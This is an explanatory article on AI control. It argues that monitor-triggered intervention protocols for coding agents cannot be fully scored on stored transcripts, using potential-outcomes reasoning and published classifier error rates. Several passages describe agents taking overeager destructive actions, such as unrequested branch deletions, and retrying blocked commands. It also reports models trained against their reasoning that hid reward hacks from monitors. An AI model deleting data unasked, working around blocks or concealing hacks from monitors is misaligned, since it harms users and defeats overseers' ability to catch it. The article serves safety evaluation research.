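# Why intervention protocols cannot be scored on fixed recorded transcripts

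## What happens after a monitor raises a flag, and what does a transcript record?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It takes an action, such as running a command or searching a database, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents sometimes do damage, so companies and researchers add a monitor, a second program that reads the agent's work and gives it a suspicion score. If the score is high enough, the system responds, for example by stopping the agent, asking it to try again or giving the task to another model. The agent, monitor, cut-off score and response together make up a protocol. AI control, a branch of AI safety research, studies how well such protocols work.

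Running a protocol to test it is slow and expensive, because every run needs calls to several models and a working environment for the agent. Transcripts of past runs cost almost nothing to reuse, and a developer may have thousands of them. How well they can replace new runs depends on what they record and on what the system does after the monitor raises a flag.

### A coding agent at work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either answers the user or asks for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message, and a single request can take hundreds of tool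 calls. Each new prompt contains the whole previous one, unless the history is so long that the program condenses it. Whatever the agent reads at one step is therefore still in its input at the next, and usually for many steps after that.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the approval system in the company's coding agent, gives an example of how such a run can go wrong. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code base. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the names of the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

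Suppose the server held forty branches and the pattern matched twelve. If the delete command runs, those twelve branches disappear, perhaps along with a colleague's unfinished work. The agent reads a confirmation, and any later listing returns twenty-eight names. If the system blocks the command, the server still holds forty branches, and the agent reads a refusal and may ask the user which branches to remove. Both runs begin with the same request and listing, but from the delete command on, the state of the server and the text the agent reads are different.

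The server in this example is part of the environment, which is everything the agent acts on, such as files, databases, websites and users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript with a message that it has booked the flight, even if the airline's database contains no reservation. So even for a run that took place, a tester may need to inspect the environment as well as the transcript. A transcript of the unblocked run shows neither the text nor the environment that would have resulted if the system had blocked the deletion.

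### Scores, thresholds and error rates

*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring, represents a run as a list of pairs, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is the output that came back. The monitor receives the user's task and some view of this list, and returns a score *s*. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor is a language model with a prompt, and it scores each run from 1 to 10. Monitors rarely read everything. The monitor in that paper sees runs with the agent's internal reasoning removed, while the classifier in Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

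The monitor raises a flag when the score *s* exceeds a threshold. Some monitors score a whole run after it ends. Others score each action before the system carries it out, and only these can prevent a flagged action.

Two rates measure how accurately a monitor flags transcripts. Suppose a tester has 220 labelled transcripts, of which 20 contain harmful behavior. If the monitor flags 15 of those 20, its true positive rate (also called recall) is 75%. If it also flags 4 of the 200 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so a true positive rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. *Back to Basics* chooses the threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate on harmless runs, because people have limited time to review flags, then looks for the monitor with the highest true positive rate at that false positive rate.

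Anthropic tested its deployed classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees and found a false positive rate of 0.4%, or roughly 40 calls. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or nine actions. Its true positive rate was therefore about 83%, though with so few cases a single action changes that rate by about two points.

These rates are per action, and a run contains many actions. At 0.4% per action, a harmless run with 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33) if the errors are independent, which they probably are not. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic notes that, at its own false-positive rate, long tasks would suffer badly if every false positive ended the session, but that in Claude Code a false positive leads to one retry, after which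 the agent usually finds another way.

### The possible responses

The mildest response is only to log the flag, which someone may review later. The agent's input is the same as it would be without a monitor.

The system can also stop the run, either permanently or until a person decides whether to continue. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The agent receives no further input unless someone resumes the run. Stopping is often a last resort after milder measures. For example, Anthropic halts Claude Code and asks the user to step in after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if there is no user to ask.

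A warning changes the agent's input but leaves the agent in charge. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that appends a correction to a tool's result before the agent reads it and continues. A firmer version also blocks the action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents an approval feature in Codex that works this way. When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction to take a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

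In resampling, the system discards the proposed action and asks the agent for its action again from the same point. If the system adds nothing to the prompt, the agent sees no sign of its earlier proposal and next reads the result of whichever proposal the system carries out. Products tend to combine resampling with a warning. In Google's browser agent for Chrome, a critic model can veto an action and send feedback to the planning model, which then makes a new plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop: the agent revises its plan based on written feedback, and the guardrail (the paper's term for the monitor) checks the revision, up to a set number of attempts.

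Trusted editing skips the second request and has a model that the developers consider safer rewrite the proposed action. The system carries out the rewritten version, and the agent then reads the result of an action it did not write. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), when a customer-support agent proposes a tool call, a reviewing model may approve it, ask the customer for more information, or replace it, as in trusted editing.

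In defer-to-trusted, a safer and often weaker model acts in the agent's place, for one step or for the rest of the run. If the agent later regains control, it reads a history that another model partly wrote. Anthropic's products include a similar handover, meant to catch misuse by users rather than misconduct by an agent. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, developers can have the same request run on a different model, and later requests in that conversation then go straight to the second model for about an hour. If the first model had begun its answer and the text was streaming to the user, the second model continues from that partial text; without streaming, it starts over. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that in the company's consumer apps, the second model handles the rest of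 the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned the feature off, the conversation pauses instead.

In incrimination, the system samples several more actions from the agent at the same point and uses them as evidence to decide whether to audit or halt the run. It executes none of these extra actions, and the agent sees none of this process. If the system decides against an audit, the original action goes ahead and the run continues as before.

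### Detection, safety and usefulness

True and false positive rates measure how well a monitor catches bad behavior. To find out whether the monitor makes the whole system safer while still letting it get the work done, a tester needs measures of the protocol itself.

Sawarni and colleagues write *Y*(π) for the result of a run in which an intervention policy π is in force throughout, and define the policy's value as the average result, *V*(π) = E[*Y*(π)]. The same definition works when π is a whole protocol. If *Y* is 1 when a run ends without the harm in question and 0 when it does not, *V* is the protocol's safety. If *Y* is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 when it does not, or is a task score, *V* is its usefulness. A tester estimates both by running the protocol many times and averaging the results. If 3 of 100 runs end in harm and 71 complete the task, estimated safety is 97%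 and estimated usefulness is 71%. Both numbers are needed, because a protocol that stopped every run before the agent's first action would prevent all harm but complete no tasks.

The words "in force throughout" matter in this definition because an intervention at step five can change the agent's actions at steps six and seven, and therefore the later opportunities to intervene. Sawarni and colleagues accordingly treat the number of these opportunities in a run as something the protocol can change. They conclude that recorded runs can suggest where an intervention might help but cannot establish its effect without further evidence.

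In practice, a guardrail can judge actions accurately without making an agent much safer. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer, both on single actions and in complete runs. On 324 single actions, each with a screenshot of the moment before it, the best guardrail judged 79.9% correctly. They then used that guardrail in complete runs of 45 tasks, each with a hazard planted in the environment. Unsafe completions fell from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), while safe completions stayed at 28 (62.2%). A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The guardrail was also markedly less accurate on actions from these hazardous tasks than on the full set, which may partly explain why the gain was small. Still, nobody could have calculated the rate of unsafe completions from the guardrail's accuracy on single actions.

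Tests of the second sort have been less common. Sun and colleagues observe that researchers have largely evaluated guardrails in isolation, which leaves open whether the interventions make the agent behave more safely afterwards. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, with an illustrative set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 needed review because they reached outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area in which it may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Transcripts from an agent without a reviewer would have let a tester count the denials, but they would not have contained the seven continuations, which show how the reviewer affected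 safety and usefulness.

Testers can use replay, live runs or branching. Replay means scoring stored transcripts without letting any agent act, which is enough to measure a monitor's error rates on those transcripts. In a live run, the models and the environment react to what has just happened. Branching combines the two. The tester takes the prefix, which is the part of a recorded run up to a chosen step, rebuilds the environment as it was at that step, and continues live. People use these terms differently, especially "replay". OpenAI writes that it "replayed" past deployment environments to test new safeguards, but these were live runs by the definitions here, because the model acted afresh in them. The company notes that the model would not necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction.

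Replay needs by far the fewest resources of these methods, and most developers already have the transcripts. How much can a tester learn from it about the safety and usefulness of a protocol that responds to its own flags, and when does the tester have to let the models act?

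## What can a fixed set of transcripts measure correctly?

A protocol changes a run only by responding to a flag. Before the first flag, the agent reads the same text and works in the same environment as it would without a monitor, so a recording of an unmonitored run is as good as a new run up to that point. This holds exactly under a few conditions, and it determines which numbers a tester can get from stored transcripts.

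### The run up to the first flag

Suppose two copies of an agent start the same task in identical environments, with the same random draws at every step. One runs without intervention and produces the stored transcript. The other runs under a protocol. At step one, both copies have read the same prompt, so they propose the same action. If the monitor does not flag it, both environments execute it and return the same output, so both copies start step two with the same history. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the runs can differ only after the monitor raises its first flag and the protocol responds.

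Real runs do not share random draws, so the claim is really about probabilities. Write hᵢ for the history after step i, meaning the task and all actions and outputs so far. Let p(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the agent proposes action aᵢ, f(hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) the probability that the monitor flags it, and q(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) the probability that the environment returns output oᵢ. For a given task, the probability that a run passes through the history hₖ without a flag is

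P(hₖ and no flag) = ∏ p(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) · [1 − f(hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)] · q(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), for i = 1, …, k.

This product does not depend on the response to a flag, so its value is the same whether a flag leads to a log entry, a block or a handover to another model. Multiplying it by p · f for the next step gives the probability that the first flag comes at step k + 1, on a particular action, and that probability does not depend on the response either.

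Anything a tester can calculate from a run up to its first flagged action therefore has the same average in the recordings as under the protocol. This includes the share of runs flagged, the step of the first flag, and the harm done before it. If the monitor never flags a run, this includes the whole run and its outcome.

A fixed transcript cannot show how many flags would follow the first one under a protocol that blocks flagged actions. Suppose the monitor would flag a recorded run at steps 5, 8 and 9. The agent took the actions at steps 8 and 9 after its step 5 action had gone through. If the protocol had blocked that action, the agent would have read a refusal, and might then have triggered no more flags or ten more.

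Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded runs, 30 of which ended in harm. A new monitor, which checks each action before it is carried out, flags 80 of the runs. It misses five of the harmful runs and flags three others only after the harm. These counts carry over to any protocol that uses this monitor, so about 8% of runs will contain a flag, and in about 0.8% the harm will occur before the protocol can respond. In the other 77 flagged runs, the outcome depends on how the protocol responds, so without further assumptions the total number of harmful runs could be anywhere from 8 to 85.

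The argument holds only if all three factors in the formula are the same in deployment as in the recordings. An agent that behaves differently because it knows or suspects a monitor is watching has a different p from the first step onward. Product settings can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page for Claude Code, compares manual mode, in which the user approves most actions, with auto mode, in which the classifier reviews them. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If asked to clean up old branches, an agent in manual mode might ask which ones, while the same model in auto mode might issue the command without asking. Transcripts from manual mode could therefore understate how often there is something for the classifier to flag in auto mode.

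The user is part of the environment and, in manual mode, also a monitor. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a rejection is an intervention, so a tester can use a recording that contains one as evidence about a different protocol only up to the rejection.

The transcripts must contain everything the monitor reads. Anthropic's classifier now also receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a code base, and whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push. A tester cannot score this version exactly on older transcripts that lack this information.

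A protocol may also have several parts that intervene. Auto mode includes a probe that scans tool results for injected instructions, meaning text in a file or web page meant to redirect the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text the agent reads. The first such warning ends the comparison just as a block does, even if the classifier has flagged nothing.

### Logging and stopping

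If the system only logs its flags, the run under the protocol is the same as the recorded one. Every flag therefore counts, including those after the first, and the protocol's safety and usefulness are those of the recorded runs. Researchers can also use the log to learn about the agent. Google DeepMind (2026) analyzed a million coding-agent tasks and sorted the flagged events by type of threat. Most came from an agent misreading its instructions or being overeager to reach the user's goal, not from adversarial intent. The company also used this research to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, which lets it respond in real time to problems such as unintended data deletion. Once a monitor's flags lead to such responses, only the figures up to the first flag can be taken from the recordings.

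Replay can also score a whole protocol that stops the run for good at the first flag, provided that the tester knows what a stopped run is worth. The run under this protocol is an initial part of a recorded run, so nothing is missing from the transcript. If *T* is the step of the first flag and *v*(h) is the value of a run that the system stopped after history h, the protocol's value is

*V*(stop) = average over the recorded runs of: *Y* if the monitor never flags the run, and *v*(h up to *T*) if it does.

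Without calling the agent again, the developer can use the same 1,000 runs to score a system that blocks the flagged action and ends the run. This assumes that stopping does no harm of its own and that a stopped run counts as a failed task. Harm then occurs in 8 runs instead of 30, so safety rises from 97.0% to 99.2%. If the monitor flags 40 of the 700 successful runs before they finish, usefulness falls from 70% to 66%.

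The value of a stop is often less certain than this. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than finishing or never starting would have, and a transcript may not show how bad that state is. A stop can also be temporary. For example, OpenAI's monitor can pause a session that the user then allows to continue, and no recording shows what the agent does after the pause. Even a user who loses the session permanently may retry the task with a reworded request. The tester has to decide whether that second attempt counts towards the protocol's usefulness, and if it does, replay is no longer enough.

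### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic has published scores for auto mode on fixed sets of actions, as well as figures from live sessions. Auto mode does more than log actions, and it doesn't stop at the first flag. Its classifier skips read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, and reviews everything else in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter's answer is to block, the same model reviews the same input again, this time reasoning before it decides.

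Anthropic measured each stage's error rates on the employees' tool calls, the overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Real tool calls (10,000): wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions (52): missed | Synthetic data leaks (1,000): missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 6.6% figure works out to 3.4 of 52 actions, which is not a whole number. It is presumably an average over several passes, since a language model does not always give the same answer twice.

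The 17% matters most for safety and rests on the fewest cases. Treating it as nine misses in 52, a tester can calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions from small samples. With *r* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

or about 9% and 30%. The data are therefore compatible with a classifier that misses one overeager action in eleven and with one that misses almost one in three.

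That interval accounts only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out whatever nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook what people overlook, its true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which probably makes the 6.6% somewhat better than it would be on new actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the dangerous operation, such as a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. How often that happens surely depends on how users phrase their requests, and Anthropic's employees may phrase theirs differently from other people.

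There are more synthetic cases, and their interval is much narrower, roughly 4% to 7%. But nobody knows how often a real agent would attempt such actions, so the 5.7% cannot be converted into a share of runs.

False alarms are easier to measure, but they accumulate over a run. If errors were independent, the two stages together would flag about 33% of harmless runs with 100 checked actions, and the first stage alone would flag nearly all of them (1 − 0.915¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9999). Independence is doubtful, because an unusual but legitimate task can trigger the classifier repeatedly. The two stages together produce an average of 0.4 false flags per 100 harmless actions, and if these came in groups of four, only 10% of runs would contain any.

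A tester with whole transcripts doesn't need to assume that errors are independent and can count the runs that contain a flag. By the first-flag argument, that count also holds for the live system, but the average number of flags per run does not. Anthropic reports a live figure of this kind for one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. Some of those denials will have been correct, and the length of the sessions is unknown, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes the 33%. If errors were independent and no denials were correct, it would correspond to about 26 checked actions per session.

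A fixed action is also enough to compare two reviewers. For the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose, so the study measured only detection. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a human reviewer, f therefore depends on how many prompts have come before, and showing people recorded actions in shuffled order would give the wrong rates.

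In the live product, the agent can continue after a block. It receives the denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this design deny-and-continue. The figures in the table stop at the denial, so they don't measure whether the agent's next action is safe, whether the user gets the work done, or how often a session reaches the limit of three denials in a row or twenty in total.

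Someone with the transcripts could count how often the classifier flags three consecutive actions, but in those recordings the first flagged action went through. In the live product, the agent would read a refusal instead. It may then switch to something harmless, which means the recorded count is too high, or try a variation on the same command, which means the count may be too low. In harmless runs of 100 checked actions with independent errors, roughly one action in six comes after the first false flag, and the live agent might have done something else at each of those points.

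For the same reason, the table does not show that auto mode prevents 83% of the harm from overeager actions. The true share could be lower if agents often reach the same result another way, or higher if an early denial makes them more careful for the rest of the session.

The August 2026 article does report a measurement from real sessions, including their continuations. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions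 in auto mode. The gap was present at every severity level tested.

This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but the comparison is weak. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or better habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the pipeline may flag sessions more readily in one mode than in the other. If both modes had the same total number of sessions, but the pipeline flagged 380 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, then 24 harmful sessions in each flagged group would produce these percentages with no difference in harm. Nothing suggests that the imbalance was that large, and the testers' poor record makes it plausible that auto mode has a real advantage over manual approval, but the size of the effect is unknown.

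The evidence on usefulness has the same weakness. At business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). But people who submit many pull requests may be the ones who want fewer interruptions and so choose auto mode.

Giving every system the same tasks would remove the effect of users' choices. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this, running several approval systems live, including auto mode, with one model as the agent throughout. For the systems outside Claude Code, the test program undoes a blocked command and returns the reason to the agent, which has up to 60 steps to finish. The paper's version of auto mode uses Claude Code's own rules and prompt but another company's model as the classifier, so the auto mode results would not transfer directly to Anthropic's product.

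### A changed monitor and a changed agent

Old transcripts remain useful when a developer replaces the monitor. Claude Code's default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, but the classifier in the table above ran on Sonnet 4.6. The old percentages no longer apply, but anyone who has kept the transcripts and any other input the new classifier reads can easily score them again.

Recordings are particularly good for comparing two versions of a monitor, because both judge the same cases and randomness in the agent's behavior can't affect the comparison. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts, and Anthropic then improved its classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell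 from 12% to 7%.

A new version of the agent is a bigger problem, because it changes p, and with it every quantity in the first-flag argument. Even if the monitor judges each kind of action as well as before, its overall detection rate can change. Suppose it catches 95% of reckless deletions and 60% of misused credentials. If four fifths of an agent's harmful actions are reckless deletions and the rest are misused credentials, the monitor catches 88% of them overall. If the next version makes far fewer deletions and the proportions are reversed, the monitor catches 67%. The new agent may well do less harm in total, but a developer who relies on the old 88% will overestimate how many of its harmful actions the monitor catches.

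The recordings mislead more seriously if the developer has trained the agent under the monitor. Training that lowers the agent's reward whenever the monitor raises a flag can teach it to behave better, but can also teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor does not flag. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

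A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would catch 88.8% of hacks on transcripts from the start of that training run and 63.6% on transcripts from the end. A developer who measured the monitor only at the start would not see the decline.

Such accidents have happened at more than one company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the model's written reasoning, to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This exposure does not prove that the models' reasoning became less informative, and the effect may depend on what the training rewards. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* mentions a framework for working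 out when developers can optimize written reasoning without making it much harder to read.

The cautious policy is to keep monitors separate from training. Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Claude Code's classifier does not read the agent's reasoning, so changes in that reasoning would not directly affect the classifier. Training an agent in sessions where denials reduce its reward would tend to change its actions, and the tester cannot tell from transcripts recorded before the training whether the agent learned to avoid causing harm or only to avoid being flagged. The first-flag argument holds again for new transcripts from the trained agent, but to calculate a detection rate, the tester also needs to determine which of those runs were harmful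 without relying on the monitor.

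## Why does the recording stop being evidence once the system responds?

If a new monitor would flag a recorded run, the recording shows only how the run ended with the agent left alone. The tester wants to know how it would have ended if the system had responded, as it would have under the protocol. Statisticians have a standard notation for questions like this.

### Several outcomes for one run

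*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) describes a model, building on Donald Rubin's work, in which each unit *u*, such as a patient or a pupil, has two potential outcomes, *Y*ₜ(*u*) if it gets the treatment and *Y*c(*u*) if it gets the alternative. The treatment's effect on that unit is *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*c(*u*). Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic program can't also spend that year on the old one.

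A flagged run can end differently depending on how the system responds, even with the same task, history and environment state at the moment of the flag. Its outcome is *Y*₀ if the system does nothing, and each possible response has its own outcome, such as *Y*defer or *Y*resample. A recording of an unmonitored agent contains only *Y*₀. To find out whether deferring beats doing nothing, a tester needs *Y*defer − *Y*₀, but the recording lacks *Y*defer. To choose between deferring and resampling, the tester needs *Y*defer − *Y*resample, and the recording contains neither term.

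Language models add randomness, so an agent that starts twice from the same point may finish differently, and it is more useful to work with averages. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) write *Q*ₐ(*h*) for the expected result of choosing option *a* after history *h*, so the advantage of intervening is *Q*intervene(*h*) − *Q*continue(*h*). A monitor that predicts failure provides information about only the second term, *Q*continue(*h*). In their example, two runs have the same high failure score, but a stronger model could still rescue one, while the other will fail no matter who acts next. Both recordings end in failure, so the tester cannot tell from the endings which run was worth handing over.

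Holland describes two solutions to the fundamental problem. The statistical solution is to treat some units and not others, then compare the averages. The scientific solution is to assume that two situations are similar enough to substitute for each other, as when an engineer tests the same machine twice. Branching uses the scientific solution, because the tester rebuilds the environment at the flag and assumes the copy matches the original. Zhang and colleagues check that assumption by comparing each rebuilt run with the recording step by step. Both solutions require somebody to carry out the response in at least some runs, and an archive of uninterrupted runs contains none.

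### The missing term

The economist Charles Manski used the law of total probability to separate what data reveal about an average outcome from what they leave open, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains. The same step works for a protocol with response *r*:

*V*(protocol) = P(no flag) · E[*Y*₀ | no flag] + P(flag) · E[*Y*ᵣ | flag].

Here *Y*ᵣ is the outcome when the protocol stays in force from the first flag to the end of the run. By the first-flag argument, replay supplies every factor except the last. For the flagged runs, the archive contains E[*Y*₀ | flag], the average outcome of those runs when nobody responded.

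An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that factor. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded runs. Of these, 50 end in harm, and none of the 50 completes its task. The other 950 are harmless, and 760 of them complete their tasks. A monitor flags 40 of the harmful runs, each time before the harm, and 95 of the harmless ones, 76 of which had completed. It therefore has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. The 865 runs without a flag contain 10 harms and 684 completions, so

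harm rate = (10 + harms in the 135 flagged runs) / 1,000,

completion rate = (684 + completions in the 135 flagged runs) / 1,000.

To calculate harm and completion rates from replay alone, the tester has to assume how the 135 flagged runs would have turned out. A natural assumption is that a flag prevents the harm and leaves other work unaffected. The flagged runs would then have no harms and 76 completions, giving overall rates of 1.0% harm and 76.0% completion. These rates are the same however the system responds to a flag, because the calculation ignores the response.

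Suppose the developer runs two protocols live. With defer-to-trusted, none of the flagged runs cause harm, but the weaker model completes only 54 of the 135 tasks. With resampling, 20 flagged runs still cause harm and 85 complete their tasks, some because a second attempt succeeds where the first would have failed.

| | Harms in 135 flagged runs | Completions in 135 flagged runs | Harm, all runs | Completion, all runs |
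|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor (as recorded) | 40 | 76 | 5.0% | 76.0% |
| Replay, assuming flags prevent harm | 0 | 76 | 1.0% | 76.0% |
| Defer-to-trusted | 0 | 54 | 1.0% | 73.8% |
| Resampling | 20 | 85 | 3.0% | 76.9% |

For defer-to-trusted, the replay estimate gets safety right and overstates completion by 2.2 points. For resampling, it gives a third of the true harm rate and slightly understates completion. The monitor and its error rates are the same throughout.

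Replay also cannot help the developer choose between resampling and deferring, because it rates them as equally good. Per 1,000 runs, resampling completes 31 more tasks than deferring and causes 20 more harms. Deferring is better if one harm is worse than losing about one and a half completed tasks, as is surely true of a harm like a deleted database. If the harm is a minor annoyance, resampling might be better.

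Collecting more recordings would not help. With 1,000 runs, the tester knows the share of flagged runs, 13.5%, to within about two percentage points. With 100,000 runs, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points, but the system still did not respond in any of them.

### What each response changes at the next step

The recording of the branch deletion next shows twenty-eight branches on the server and a confirmation that the agent reads. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) describes an agent and its environment as a closed loop, because the action at step *k* determines what the agent observes at step *k* + 1. Anyone who changes one action in a recording and keeps the rest treats the loop as open.

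Under defer-to-trusted, a different model takes the next action. It might ask the user which branches to remove, or delete only the local copies. If it asks, the server still holds forty branches, and the user's answer exists in no recording. In Gonuguntla's experiments, switching models early usually changed the next action. The trusted model also works from a history that another model wrote, and may pick up some of that model's habits. If the first agent later takes over again, it may treat the trusted model's actions as its own. Later chances to flag also change because the monitor now reads the trusted model's actions, and nobody can infer from the first agent's transcripts how often it will flag them.

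Resampling without a warning changes only which action the system carries out. If the system keeps drawing until the monitor passes a proposal, the probability that it carries out action *a* is

p(*a* | *h*) · [1 − f(*h*, *a*)] / Σ p(*b* | *h*) · [1 − f(*h*, *b*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *b* that the agent might propose, and p and f are, as before, the probabilities that the agent proposes an action and that the monitor flags it. Suppose that at this point the agent proposes the large deletion half the time, a smaller but still harmful deletion 10% of the time, and a question to the user 40% of the time. The monitor always flags the large deletion and never flags the other two. After a flag, the agent then asks the user in 80% of cases and carries out the smaller deletion in 20%. One flagged run in five still ends in harm, although the monitor catches every large deletion. The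 transcript contains a single draw from this distribution, the one that triggered the flag, and so gives no clue to the other proposals or their probabilities.

Trusted editing can leave the agent unaware of the change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies such a response, where the agent gets the modified action back as if it were the original. In one example, the system replaces a sensitive identifier in a tool call with a placeholder, which the agent then uses in its later reasoning. The recorded continuation, however, repeats the raw identifier. A monitor that looks for raw identifiers would flag that continuation repeatedly, but might have nothing to flag in the live one.

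The text in an agent's history can affect its results even when the environment stays the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced all the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. About a quarter of the outcomes changed, but the overall success rate rose only from 69% to 75%. In a smaller test, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies gave almost the same average effect, so the shorter history does not explain the change. The average effect was a clear gain on function-calling tasks and a clear loss on coding tasks.

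Li and colleagues also edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse in them than when it got the whole task at once. At 57.6% of the positions, the edit didn't change the final score. But among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong results, 48.4% had at least one position where a single edit turned failure into success. That figure probably overstates the effect of a typical edit. The conversations had already failed, and each had several positions where an edit could change the result. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest edits twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. A trusted model would also usually write something much closer to the original than "Acknowledged". The experiment is also partly a replay, as Li and colleagues note, because a real user might have responded differently to the edited reply.

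Incrimination is the exception among the four responses because, if the system decides against an audit, the action, the environment, the agent's history and the monitor's later scores are all as recorded. But the transcript lacks the evidence for that decision. Suppose the system draws ten extra proposals. In one run, nine of them are deletions like the first. In another, the deletion was a rare draw, and nine of the extra proposals are questions to the user. The transcripts of these two runs can be identical up to the flag, though the system would probably audit the first run and let the second continue.

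For the other three responses, the first flag also affects how much the later ones matter. Sawarni and colleagues write *Y*ₜ(*a*; π) for the outcome if the system takes option *a* at intervention point *t* and follows policy π afterwards, so even the effect of one response depends on what the protocol does later. They warn that adding up the effects of single interventions does not generally give the effect of a whole policy. Suppose an agent whose deletion fails tries again one step later. If the system blocks only the first attempt, the second one deletes the branches, and if it blocks only at the later step, the branches are already gone. Neither block prevents the deletion alone, but a protocol that makes both does.

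### How one difference leads to others

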